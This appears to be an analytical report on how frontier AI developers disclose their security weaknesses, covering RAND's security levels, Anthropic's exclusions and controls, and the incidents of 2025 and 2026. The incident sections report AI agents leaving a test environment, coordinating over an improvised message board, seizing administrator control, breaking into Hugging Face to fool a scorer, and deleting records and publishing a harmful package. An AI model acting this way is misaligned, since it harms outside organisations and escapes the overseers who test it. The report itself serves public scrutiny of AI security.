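# How candidly AI developers describe their own security weaknesses, and whether outsiders can check

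## What counts as a security weakness, and what it means to disclose one

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Criminals and foreign governments have good reasons to want what these companies hold. The companies now publish documents describing which attackers they expect to stop, which security controls they run and, in some cases, what has gone wrong. Customers, legislators and competitors read these documents, and presumably attackers do too.

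A security weakness is any gap that would let someone steal, alter or misuse a developer's models or systems, or let a model act outside the environment its developer permits. This definition is deliberately broader than the theft of model weights, where most writing on the subject starts.

### Why weights matter

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Training adjusts them gradually over a very large amount of data, and the result is a set of files. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage estimates that a model with a trillion weights would take up a few terabytes, which ordinary commercial storage can hold.

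Model weights cost far more to produce than to use. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a non-profit research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both old models by now. A thief avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its parts, and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at under half a cent for roughly 750 words, and a thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

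Theft also lets someone use the model without the developer's safeguards. When a customer uses a model through the developer's service, every request passes through the developer's machines, so the developer can screen it with classifiers (filters that look for dangerous requests), log it, and close the account. The developer can do none of this when a thief runs a stolen copy elsewhere. The copy still has the training that taught the model to refuse certain requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites evidence that a relatively small number of further training examples can remove such refusals and leave the model's abilities intact. A thief also has no reputation or licence to lose, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out, and the developer cannot recall the copy.

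A model's weights are worth stealing, and so are the research ideas behind it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with these ideas, which no one can lock up as a single file because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads. Someone can give some of them away in a short conversation. Weights get the most attention partly because they are large and sit in known places, and few people need direct access to them.

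### The RAND levels

RAND's 2024 study also supplied the scale that developers and their critics now use. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. The researchers listed 38 ways of stealing weights, estimated which attackers could manage each one, and worked out what a defender would need. From this they defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which includes everything in the levels below it.

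| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Some of what RAND's benchmark adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attackers who try every door without choosing a target | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software interfaces that make copying weights hard; two independent layers of security |
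| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Weight storage on a completely isolated network; eight independent layers |

RAND's definitions are more tentative for the higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system need only be one that someone could plausibly claim would thwart most of them. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt at a standard for that level, concentrates on what a company must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware purchases.

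RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So if a company announced that it was at SL4, informed people with the same facts would disagree about whether it was. There is little sign that developers offer such labels. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, and added that no one states this publicly.

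RAND's scale covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A developer could reach SL5 and still have serious weaknesses that the scale does not measure.

### Four kinds of weakness

The most familiar kind of security weakness lets outsiders steal a model or tamper with it. For example, a company may guard its main store of weights well, but an intruder finds a second copy that a researcher once put on a less protected server and forgot. RAND uses this example to show why strong security in one place does not make up for a gap in another. An intruder who tampers with a model changes its files in place, and customers keep using the altered version.

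Insiders already have some legitimate access. They may be spying, angry, or acting under threat, and they may not be employees. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on Anthropic's periodic assessment of catastrophic risks, describes an incident from April 2026. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get a key to its models, including one that Anthropic had not released generally. The contractors reached the models but not the weights. Anthropic uses the term "sophisticated insider" only for people who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights.

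In misuse, a customer or contractor uses the product in the ordinary way, without breaking in, and a safeguard fails to block a dangerous request. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one such failure, which lasted from May 2025 to April 2026.

The remaining kind of weakness is in test environments. Developers test a model's more dangerous abilities, such as hacking, on an isolated set of computers, often with the usual safeguards turned off to see what the model can do. If the isolation is flawed, the model can act on real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, according to O'Brien's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*.

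### Four kinds of statement, and what would test them

Developers' statements about security also come in four kinds, and the evidence that would test them differs a good deal.

Some developers specify which attackers their protections are meant to stop. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that its ASL-3 protections, its name for a stronger tier of safeguards, aim to stop most non-state attackers, but not state programmes or sophisticated insiders. The natural test is to hire people with the attacker's abilities and let them try. RAND's SL3 benchmark calls for roughly this, using an elite external team with a substantial budget and access to the company's designs and code. The method works less well for more capable attackers, because few testers for hire can imitate a state intelligence service, and a weaker team's failure is only weak evidence that a stronger one would fail.

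Statements about which controls exist are easier to test. The same Anthropic report lists ten, including a rule that a second employee must approve any request for access to weights. An inspector with access to the company's systems could read the settings and approval records, then request access without a second person's approval to see whether the system refuses. These checks would show that the control exists and works where the inspector looked, but not that it covers every copy of the weights.

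The best evidence for a developer's account of what went wrong is a record that someone else holds. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced on 16 July 2026 that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, reports that OpenAI said some days later that its own models were responsible. Each company's account could serve as a check on the other's. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers some events that the company reported itself and one that an outside body reported. Anthropic reported three cases in which its models got into real computer systems, which it traced to a misconfigured test environment run by a third party. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further case from its own testing.

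A second record can confirm an incident on the list, but it cannot show that the list is complete. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi welcomed how much Anthropic had chosen to reveal in August 2026, on the presumption that it was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

A company's statement that nothing has gone wrong is the hardest kind of disclosure to test, because a company that failed to notice a theft would honestly say the same thing. RAND notes that most advanced, persistent intrusions go on for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is suitably careful in saying that there were no "confirmed, publicly documented" thefts of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already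 counted one leak of a leading model, and arguably two.

A little probability shows how much hangs on detection. Let *p* be the chance, before hearing from the company, that a theft took place, and *d* the chance that the company would have noticed it. If the company truthfully reports that it has found nothing, the chance that a theft happened all the same is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

For illustration, a reader might start by putting the chance of a theft at 20 per cent. If the company would notice nine thefts in ten, its report that it knows of none lowers that chance to about 2 per cent. If it would notice only one in ten, the chance falls to about 18 per cent, and the reader has learned almost nothing. For members of the public *d* is smaller still, since the company must both notice the theft and tell them. Brundage makes the same point about incentives, noting that the public may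 never hear of a hack, in which case the company faces no consequences for it.

The practical way to check whether a developer would notice a theft is to stage one, with permission, and see whether the security team detects it. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes both manual and automated attempts of this kind. Such tests are useful because a developer's claim that nothing has gone wrong is close to untestable.

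*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an eleven-month failure in which one setting switched off both the company's filters and the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept transcripts, so it could search them afterwards, and it found no evidence of worrying misuse. That finding has some value, but its reliability depends on the transcripts and the search, and outsiders have seen neither.

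### Candour and verifiability

Candour is how fully and plainly a developer states the weaknesses it knows of, including the embarrassing ones. Verifiability is whether someone other than the developer can check whether a statement is true. People often use "transparency" to mean both, though either can occur without the other. The two evasive examples in this table are invented.

| | Outsiders can check it | Outsiders cannot check it |
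|---|---|---|
| **Frank** | OpenAI's admission that its models attacked Hugging Face, which had its own evidence of the attack | Anthropic's admission that its filters were off for eleven months, for which the company holds the records |
| **Evasive** | Asked whether a foreign state could steal its weights, a company replies that it holds a current security certificate | "We take security extremely seriously and use industry-leading protections" |

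Anyone can confirm that the certificate is genuine, but a developer who cites it has still avoided the question. A rule that rewarded only checkable statements would encourage more answers like this.

The OpenAI example doesn't fit its place in the table neatly, because Hugging Face could check what happened on its own systems but not what had happened earlier inside OpenAI's test environment. Soon after the announcement, Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls for more transparency.

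### Who hears, and how much

A developer can disclose a weakness to the public, or only to some of its staff, vetted outside reviewers, regulators or rival developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives different groups different versions of each Risk Report. The public gets a redacted version, and staff with regular clearance get one with very few redactions. At least 200 employees see the full text, so they can object if the public version misleads. When the company runs a full external review, the reviewers see everything except what the law or the company's legal rights require it to withhold, and they may publish criticism, including of the redactions.

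Unlike all of these, regulators may have the power to demand an answer. Rivals have a more practical interest because AI companies often run some of the same underlying software, as Brundage observes, and a flaw that one finds may well be present at the others.

Different audiences also need different amounts of detail. A statement that a weakness exists lets readers judge the risk, while instructions for exploiting it mainly help people who have to fix it or want to use it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out "information that could enable threat actors", which the company kept for the internal version. Anthropic's current policy is to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason. In extreme cases, this can tell readers very little. The February 2026 Risk Report has an appendix that is entirely redacted, with only a note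 that the company did so for public safety, and even the appendix's subject is not public.

Many statements fall between the two. "Contractors got in through a flaw in a data-collection platform" gives the place and the type of problem without the method. Anthropic could say that much at little risk because it had already fixed the flaw. Software companies have long followed the same sequence in coordinated vulnerability disclosure, where the finder tells the product's maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. This suits flaws that take days or weeks to patch. But a developer that can't keep out a determined state may need years of building work to fix that weakness, and if it waited for the fix before mentioning the problem, it would be silent until then.

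## What developers say about the attackers they cannot stop

Anthropic disclosed its most serious security weakness before it had a fix. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* states that defending against state hackers and certain insiders "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Other developers mostly describe the threats they intend to protect against, leaving readers to infer which ones they cannot stop.

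### Anthropic's three exclusions

The admission concerns models under ASL-3 protections, which in February included Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model. The protections have two aims. People should find it hard to misuse the model even if they keep trying, and most attackers should fail to steal the weights. Anthropic means to stop criminal hackers, hacktivists (who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. It excludes three groups:

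- State programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example by inventing a new way in or by turning an employee.
- About ten non-state groups with a state's resources or backing. These groups can build new attacks from zero-day flaws, which are flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not patched.
- Sophisticated insiders.

The last exclusion covers even ordinary employees, if they can request a few hours' access to a system that processes weights. Anthropic's ASL-3 therefore differs from RAND's similarly named SL3. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop disgruntled employees, but ASL-3 does not require protection against those who could do the most damage.

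It is also unclear whether Anthropic still promises protection against states that aren't targeting it in particular. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, quoted in the online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the company promised protection against state programmes that use "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies. The February exclusion covers only targeted programmes, which suggests that the promise still holds. But in the same report's appendix on weight security, Anthropic describes a programme to stop "most non-state attackers" and makes no such promise about states.

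The post's author raises a separate problem about corporate spies. Anthropic's earlier policy included corporate espionage teams among the attackers it covered and exempted no company, which the author reads as including teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies also sell access to Claude through their own cloud services. A rival that runs the machines hosting a model can steal it much more easily than one that has to break in from outside. In February, Anthropic still listed corporate espionage among the threats it protects against, without distinguishing rivals that host its models from those that don't.

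### The ten controls

Anthropic lists ten "notable" controls on its weights.

| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slows any large transfer out of sensitive systems, so that staff have time to notice it |
| Two-person approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Approved software only | Stops unapproved programs from running on employees' devices |
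| Hardware security keys | Ties each login to a physical key and the genuine website, so a fake login page gains little |
| Approved devices only | Lets only devices that Anthropic manages and has approved log in to systems containing weights |
| Storage restrictions | Blocks anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the protected area |
| Short sessions | Makes holders of privileged cloud accounts log in again every hour |
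| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in a less sensitive system from moving to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs in one place and flags unusual patterns automatically |
| Network location rules | Rejects sensitive operations from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials |

The limit on outgoing data is the easiest control to reason about, because the time needed to copy out a model is its size divided by the permitted speed. Two terabytes, for example, would take about half an hour at one gigabyte per second and about 23 days at one megabyte per second. The protection therefore ranges from very little to a great deal depending on the permitted speed, which Anthropic does not give in its list. Anthropic also describes the limits as network-level restrictions. At SL4, RAND asks for limits built into hardware, since an intruder who takes over the network's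 software might be able to lift a limit that the software enforces.

Most of the list deals with an outsider who has stolen an employee's password or taken over a laptop. Hardware keys, approved devices, short sessions and location rules all make stolen credentials less useful. They do much less against a sophisticated insider, who has a real key and an approved laptop and works from an approved location. The main remaining defenses against that person are the second approval, the limits on moving and storing data, and the monitoring. This partly explains why Anthropic excludes such insiders. Two of them working together would also get past the second approval.

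Anthropic presents the controls as its current practice and does not promise to keep each one. Earlier editions of its scaling policy listed specific required controls, but Anthropic says it dropped those lists because they were too rigid. The company also says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with three widely used standards for managing security and AI (SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and ISO 42001), which is a weaker claim than saying it is certified.

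Besides the fully redacted appendix, Anthropic removed part of its note on two-person approval from the public version, again citing public safety.

### What changed in August

The Next Web reported that Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July. Most coverage focused on how Anthropic's models behaved and the incidents the company admitted. The security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, is more useful on weight security.

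According to the blogger, Anthropic kept the same exclusions but added that no frontier developer can currently stop nation-state attackers and sophisticated insiders. Anthropic presumably cannot inspect its rivals' systems. Still, the claim fits RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was out of everyone's reach, and it would be surprising if a competitor had quietly solved the problem since. The claim is also convenient for Anthropic, because a shared weakness reflects less badly on any one company.

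Anthropic also gave reasons to expect the problem to get harder. It is adding computing capacity from several providers, some with less mature security than others, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders are improving their protections. Anthropic also now checks customers more closely and tries to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, so people who can no longer get what they want as customers have more reason to steal the weights.

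For this third reason, a developer that tightens its filters without improving its weight security may be shifting some of the risk from the filters to the weights. The most determined attackers are the most likely to try stealing the weights instead, and Anthropic says it cannot stop those attackers.

In August, Anthropic disclosed a stronger internal model, which it called Model 2, and said it had no current plans to release it, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but someone could still steal it.

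The August list has the same ten controls. The blogger found that Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of them, but didn't identify which six. In February, the list's visible redaction affected only one control. The increase could mean that the controls have more known gaps than before, that Anthropic wrote down gaps it had previously left out, or that its lawyers and security staff became more careful. A reader of the public version can't tell which. The redactions do show that more than half of the listed controls come with a qualification that Anthropic thinks an attacker could use.

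### A roadmap with moving dates

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* is a public list of goals, with target dates, for addressing these weaknesses. Anthropic hopes that publishing the goals will push its own departments to cooperate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that Anthropic calls the goals "ambitious but achievable", though it does not treat them as hard commitments. The company says only that falling short would reflect poorly on it.

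The most ambitious security goal was a pair of "moonshot" research projects. In one, engineers would build a mock research environment under extreme security. In the other, they would find a way to prove that an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help reveal tampering. The first phase was due on 15 May 2026. Ten days earlier, Anthropic postponed it to 30 September, saying it wanted staff to work on more ordinary improvements first.

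In the same update, Anthropic wrote that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible "inside the next 1-2 years, when powerful AI may be developed". An isolated network has no connection to the internet or to the company's other systems. RAND's benchmark for SL5, the highest level, requires one for storing weights, so Anthropic was in effect doubting that it could meet a central requirement in time. This arguably reveals more than the exclusions in the Risk Reports, which describe the present, because it concerns how long the weakness may last.

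Anthropic was more hopeful in its update of 19 October, reporting that it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the first project. It had built prototypes of its main workflows and run real work in them to see how much the extra security would reduce productivity. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future" and had started to put controls from the project into everyday use. But it had not focused on the physical security that such environments would need. For the second project, engineers had built a prototype that checks outputs in live use, and had begun attaching digital signatures to all internal traffic between models and their users. The signatures had already revealed one harmless fault.

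These steps are progress, but they fall well short of a working isolated network for the company's weights. Running a finished model in isolation is also easier than developing one there, because researchers who train models constantly need to move code and data in and out.

Under the goal "Leveling up across the board", which covers ordinary improvements, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of security upgrades by 1 July 2027. In October Anthropic added the physical security of data centres, because it is building its own. Another goal relates to the insider problem. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic wants to have central records of all its critical development work and AI systems that search those records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models.

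The dates look awkward next to Anthropic's own forecast. Anthropic says in the roadmap that AI could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then and names several of them, but not "Leveling up across the board", which has a target date some months later.

Anthropic is much more exact about the filters that block requests about biological weapons. Under a separate goal, it built an automated system to attack them and compared the results with those of outside hackers it had paid to try. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. Anthropic published those figures in the roadmap, but for the security of its weights it gives only a description, with no comparable result for attempts to steal them. Some of this difference is justified, because a published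 success rate for weight theft would help thieves decide whether to try.

### Delaying a model for security

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that calls for the industry to slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage in full. Amodei wrote that the company had set a higher bar for alignment and security for its next generation of models than it met when it decided on the delay, and that no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision.

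Anthropic has said that its security in November was inadequate for the model it was about to train. Developers rarely admit this about a specific decision, and Anthropic delayed the training because of it. Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models. Both steps disrupted its work more than was necessary just to look careful.

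Amodei did not say which attackers the new security standard should stop or which level on RAND's scale it should meet. He said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. But unless Anthropic publishes the standard, outsiders will not know whether the company met it or decided to go ahead without meeting it.

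Six weeks is enough time to close known gaps, change settings and restrict access, but not to build the facilities that RAND associates with the top levels. If pretraining starts in January, it will begin about six months before the roadmap's date for the broader security upgrades. This may matter less than it appears to, because a model's weights are worth little at the start of training and become more valuable as it goes on. The delay alone does not protect existing models, although improvements made during it could.

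Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei, in the same essay, proposed blocking the training or deployment of models above certain capabilities unless safety and security improve to match. A law of that kind would need to state the level of security required for each level of capability, which his announcement does not do.

### What the other developers have published

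By late 2025 at least 12 companies had safety frameworks, more than twice as many as a year before, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). These frameworks mostly describe the tests and protections that developers plan to use as their models improve, so a company can publish a demanding one without disclosing anything about its present security. Companies also revise them often. Anthropic's scaling policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026, so the statements below, all from 2025, may be out of date.

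Google DeepMind made the most direct use of RAND's scale. In the September 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommended a security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for a model that could give serious help with biological weapons to SL4 for one that could automate AI research. A reader can look up which attackers SL4 should stop. But the levels are recommendations for future models, and Google DeepMind did not say which level it had reached.

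Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from February 2025, came closer to an admission. For models with high-risk capabilities, Microsoft aimed to protect against most cybercrime groups and insiders. For the more dangerous "critical" category, it conceded that security practices needed further work and investment before they could be effective, though no models in that category existed yet.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 listed types of security measures for models with "High" capabilities, such as access management and independent audits, but did not identify which attackers would get past them. For "Critical" capabilities, OpenAI committed to halting development until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its forthcoming model, Astra, because the company could not rule out that the model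 had critical hacking abilities.

In its August 2025 Risk Management Framework, xAI (now SpaceXAI) made the unusually plain claim that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information. Anthropic aims to stop roughly the same attackers, but it wrote of "most" non-state attackers, while xAI described the protection as already achieved. xAI left states out of its claim without saying that they could get in. Most security professionals would infer that they could, but a legislator or customer might not.

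In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This wording would fit almost any level of security, since Meta decides what is practicable.

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Meta has done this with many models, as have DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Nobody needs to steal these models, so readers would learn little about their risks from a statement about theft. Theft still matters for the models that these companies keep to themselves, and for any model in the months before its release. Tampering matters both before and after release, because people who download a model want the version its developer made.

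### What the scores measure

In August 2025, Wang and colleagues used a rubric to score 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their voluntary commitments to the White House. One commitment was to protect unreleased model weights. The companies averaged under a quarter of the available marks on it, the lowest average for any commitment.

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, published ratings of 12 companies' safety frameworks. They used 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries, that cover how a company finds, analyses, treats and oversees risks. The best framework scored about 35 per cent and the worst about 8 per cent.

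Both studies measure what companies publish. A company with excellent security would do badly in the August study if it never discussed that security, and a good framework would earn high marks in the December one even if the company's engineers ignored it. The low marks for weight security are therefore weak evidence that weights are poorly protected, and better evidence that companies say less about weight security than about their other commitments. They might say less because their security is weak, because they are wary of helping attackers, or both.

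Scores also don't distinguish between a developer that says it cannot stop certain attackers and one that doesn't mention them. Anthropic's list of attackers it cannot stop is useful because customers and governments can see from it where the company's protection ends. A rubric that counted protections might give Anthropic no credit for the list, and might even rank it below a rival that listed the same controls but left out the attackers it couldn't stop.

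| Developer and date of statement | Attackers it aims to stop | Attackers it says it cannot stop | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Most non-state attackers and unsophisticated insiders | States that target it, about ten state-like groups, sophisticated insiders | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Depends on the recommended level | None named | SL2 to SL4 recommended, none claimed |
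| Microsoft, February 2025 | Most cybercrime groups and insiders, for high-risk models | None named, but security for critical-risk models needs more work | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Not specified | None named | None |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI), August 2025 | Motivated non-state actors | None named, with states left out | None |
| Meta, February 2025 | Hackers and thieves, as far as is practicable | None named | None |

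## Security incidents of 2025 and 2026 and how they became public

Most of the publicly known security failures at frontier developers came to light between April and October 2026. In the best documented ones, the developers' own models got out of tests and into other people's computers, and nobody broke into a developer to steal its weights. The public learned of these incidents from a victim, a government tester or the developer itself, anywhere from days to more than seven months later.

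### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, was the first to disclose the break-in. On 16 July 2026 it announced that it had caught an autonomous AI agent in its systems but did not know whose it was. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research network. A day later OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced after the break-in. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

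In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the models' hacking ability with the usual safeguards off. The models had escaped a sealed test environment and searched Hugging Face's database for the test's answers. OpenAI added that its own security team had discovered the activity. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but Hugging Face had caught the break-in on its own systems and told the public three days before OpenAI's tool raised the alarm.

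The announcement did not mention any earlier warning signs. Those came out five weeks later, on 26 August, in the technical report and in a summary, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

- **Late May:** An internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on a shared internal service and reaching the internet when they should have had no access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, saw that they were using the improvised message board, and advised that the test did not need to stop.
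- **5 July:** The shared service had failed the night before, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the message board or did not understand what it meant. It accepts that some early signs could have led to a faster response. The August account is much less flattering than the July one. In July, OpenAI described models that had escaped a sealed environment and a security team that had noticed. The August account showed that staff had seen parts of the problem three times and that the tests had resumed after a short break.

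OpenAI also had to revise its explanation of why the agents attacked. It asked two outside groups to examine the events of 7 to 13 July: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports the two groups' finding that the agents could already produce the test's answers when they attacked, and that they did so mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI agrees in its summary that most of the agents already had the right answer.

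OpenAI's account of which models took part also changed. The first announcement mentioned GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unnamed model. About a week later, Fortune (2026) pointed out that there might be others, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said only that the company had mentioned two out of a combination. On 28 July OpenAI stated that no model planned for upcoming release was involved "in exploiting Hugging Face". The August report confirms that two models took part in that intrusion. It also describes a separate break-in to OpenAI's own research systems, which lasted until 19 July and involved a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release. OpenAI stresses that this was a distinct model with different later training. The July statement was accurate, but only because it was limited to Hugging Face, which a reader could easily have missed.

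Some of the disclosures are very brief. In the 28 July update, OpenAI mentioned in a parenthesis that its models had got into "a few accounts" during other tests, but it gave no dates and didn't name the services. The August report refers to one affected service only as "Organization 1". It also reveals that on 26 May, agents working on an unrelated research task used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this led to the July incident.

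Forlini found two larger gaps. OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents, and its 37-page report is almost all text. Hugging Face's report of 29 July is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. The outside groups' work does not cover the period before 7 July, because OpenAI had asked them to examine only that one week.

### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

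OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, a week after the search began. However, the earliest incident dated from April, and nobody had noticed it for about three months.

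All three incidents happened in test environments belonging to Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In the incident with the most serious impact, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems installed in about an hour. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application and stopped after concluding that the target was real.

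Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that six accounted for the three incidents. It managed to reach two of the three organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents might never have become public, whereas Hugging Face had detected its intruder and would have kept looking for the source. Anthropic did not name the organisations. It withheld most of the transcripts to protect them, but promised to release one with light redactions.

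The count of three was wrong. In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January 2026. The July search had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering records for METR, which it had asked to investigate. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated first pass flagged, and Anthropic found no further case that was as serious.

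The later assessment also makes the first account look too mild. In July, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and accessed the database. In its later summary of the incident, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had also described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, reasoning that Claude had thought the real systems were part of the exercise. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the systems were real. "In retrospect, we should have avoided making such strong claims," it wrote, attributing the weakness of the first analysis to its wish to publish quickly.

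OpenAI's first account needed similar corrections. A developer that publishes within days will get some things wrong, and critics who treat every correction as proof of bad faith give it a reason to wait next time. But all the main corrections, at both companies, made the developer look worse, so readers should probably assume that a first account leaves out unflattering facts.

On 31 August, Anthropic explained why it had missed the incidents for so long. In a company-wide security effort that began in April, it had overlooked tests of this kind, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of transcripts.

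Irregular had also been testing OpenAI's models. On 29 July, two days after hearing from Anthropic, Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had let a model break into a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August but did not say when the test took place. It added that Irregular had reported related incidents "involving other labs". Anthropic is clearly one of these labs, and the plural may mean there were others.

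### The UK government's test

The UK AI Security Institute had its own incident while testing models from both companies. It had given the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had turned off the filters that block hacking. The tests started on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The institute told OpenAI on 3 August and published its report on 4 August.

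The institute ran one challenge 122 times, and agents acted against real targets in ten of those runs, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*. The institute counted 19 separate actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious action, an agent tried to get hidden malicious code accepted into a public software project.

The institute found ten runs in 122, about 8 per cent, while Anthropic's first search found six in 141,006, or roughly one in 23,500. The difference is weak evidence about how the models behave, because the two counts were made under different conditions. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted lesser actions, such as registering accounts with outside services. Anthropic counted only break-ins, across a mixed collection of tests.

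Developers usually control the first account of an incident, but in this case they did not. The institute held the transcripts, and Anthropic had still not reviewed them when it published its Risk Report ten days later. In its post about the case, OpenAI referred to its competitor only as "another lab".

### The failures in Anthropic's August Risk Report

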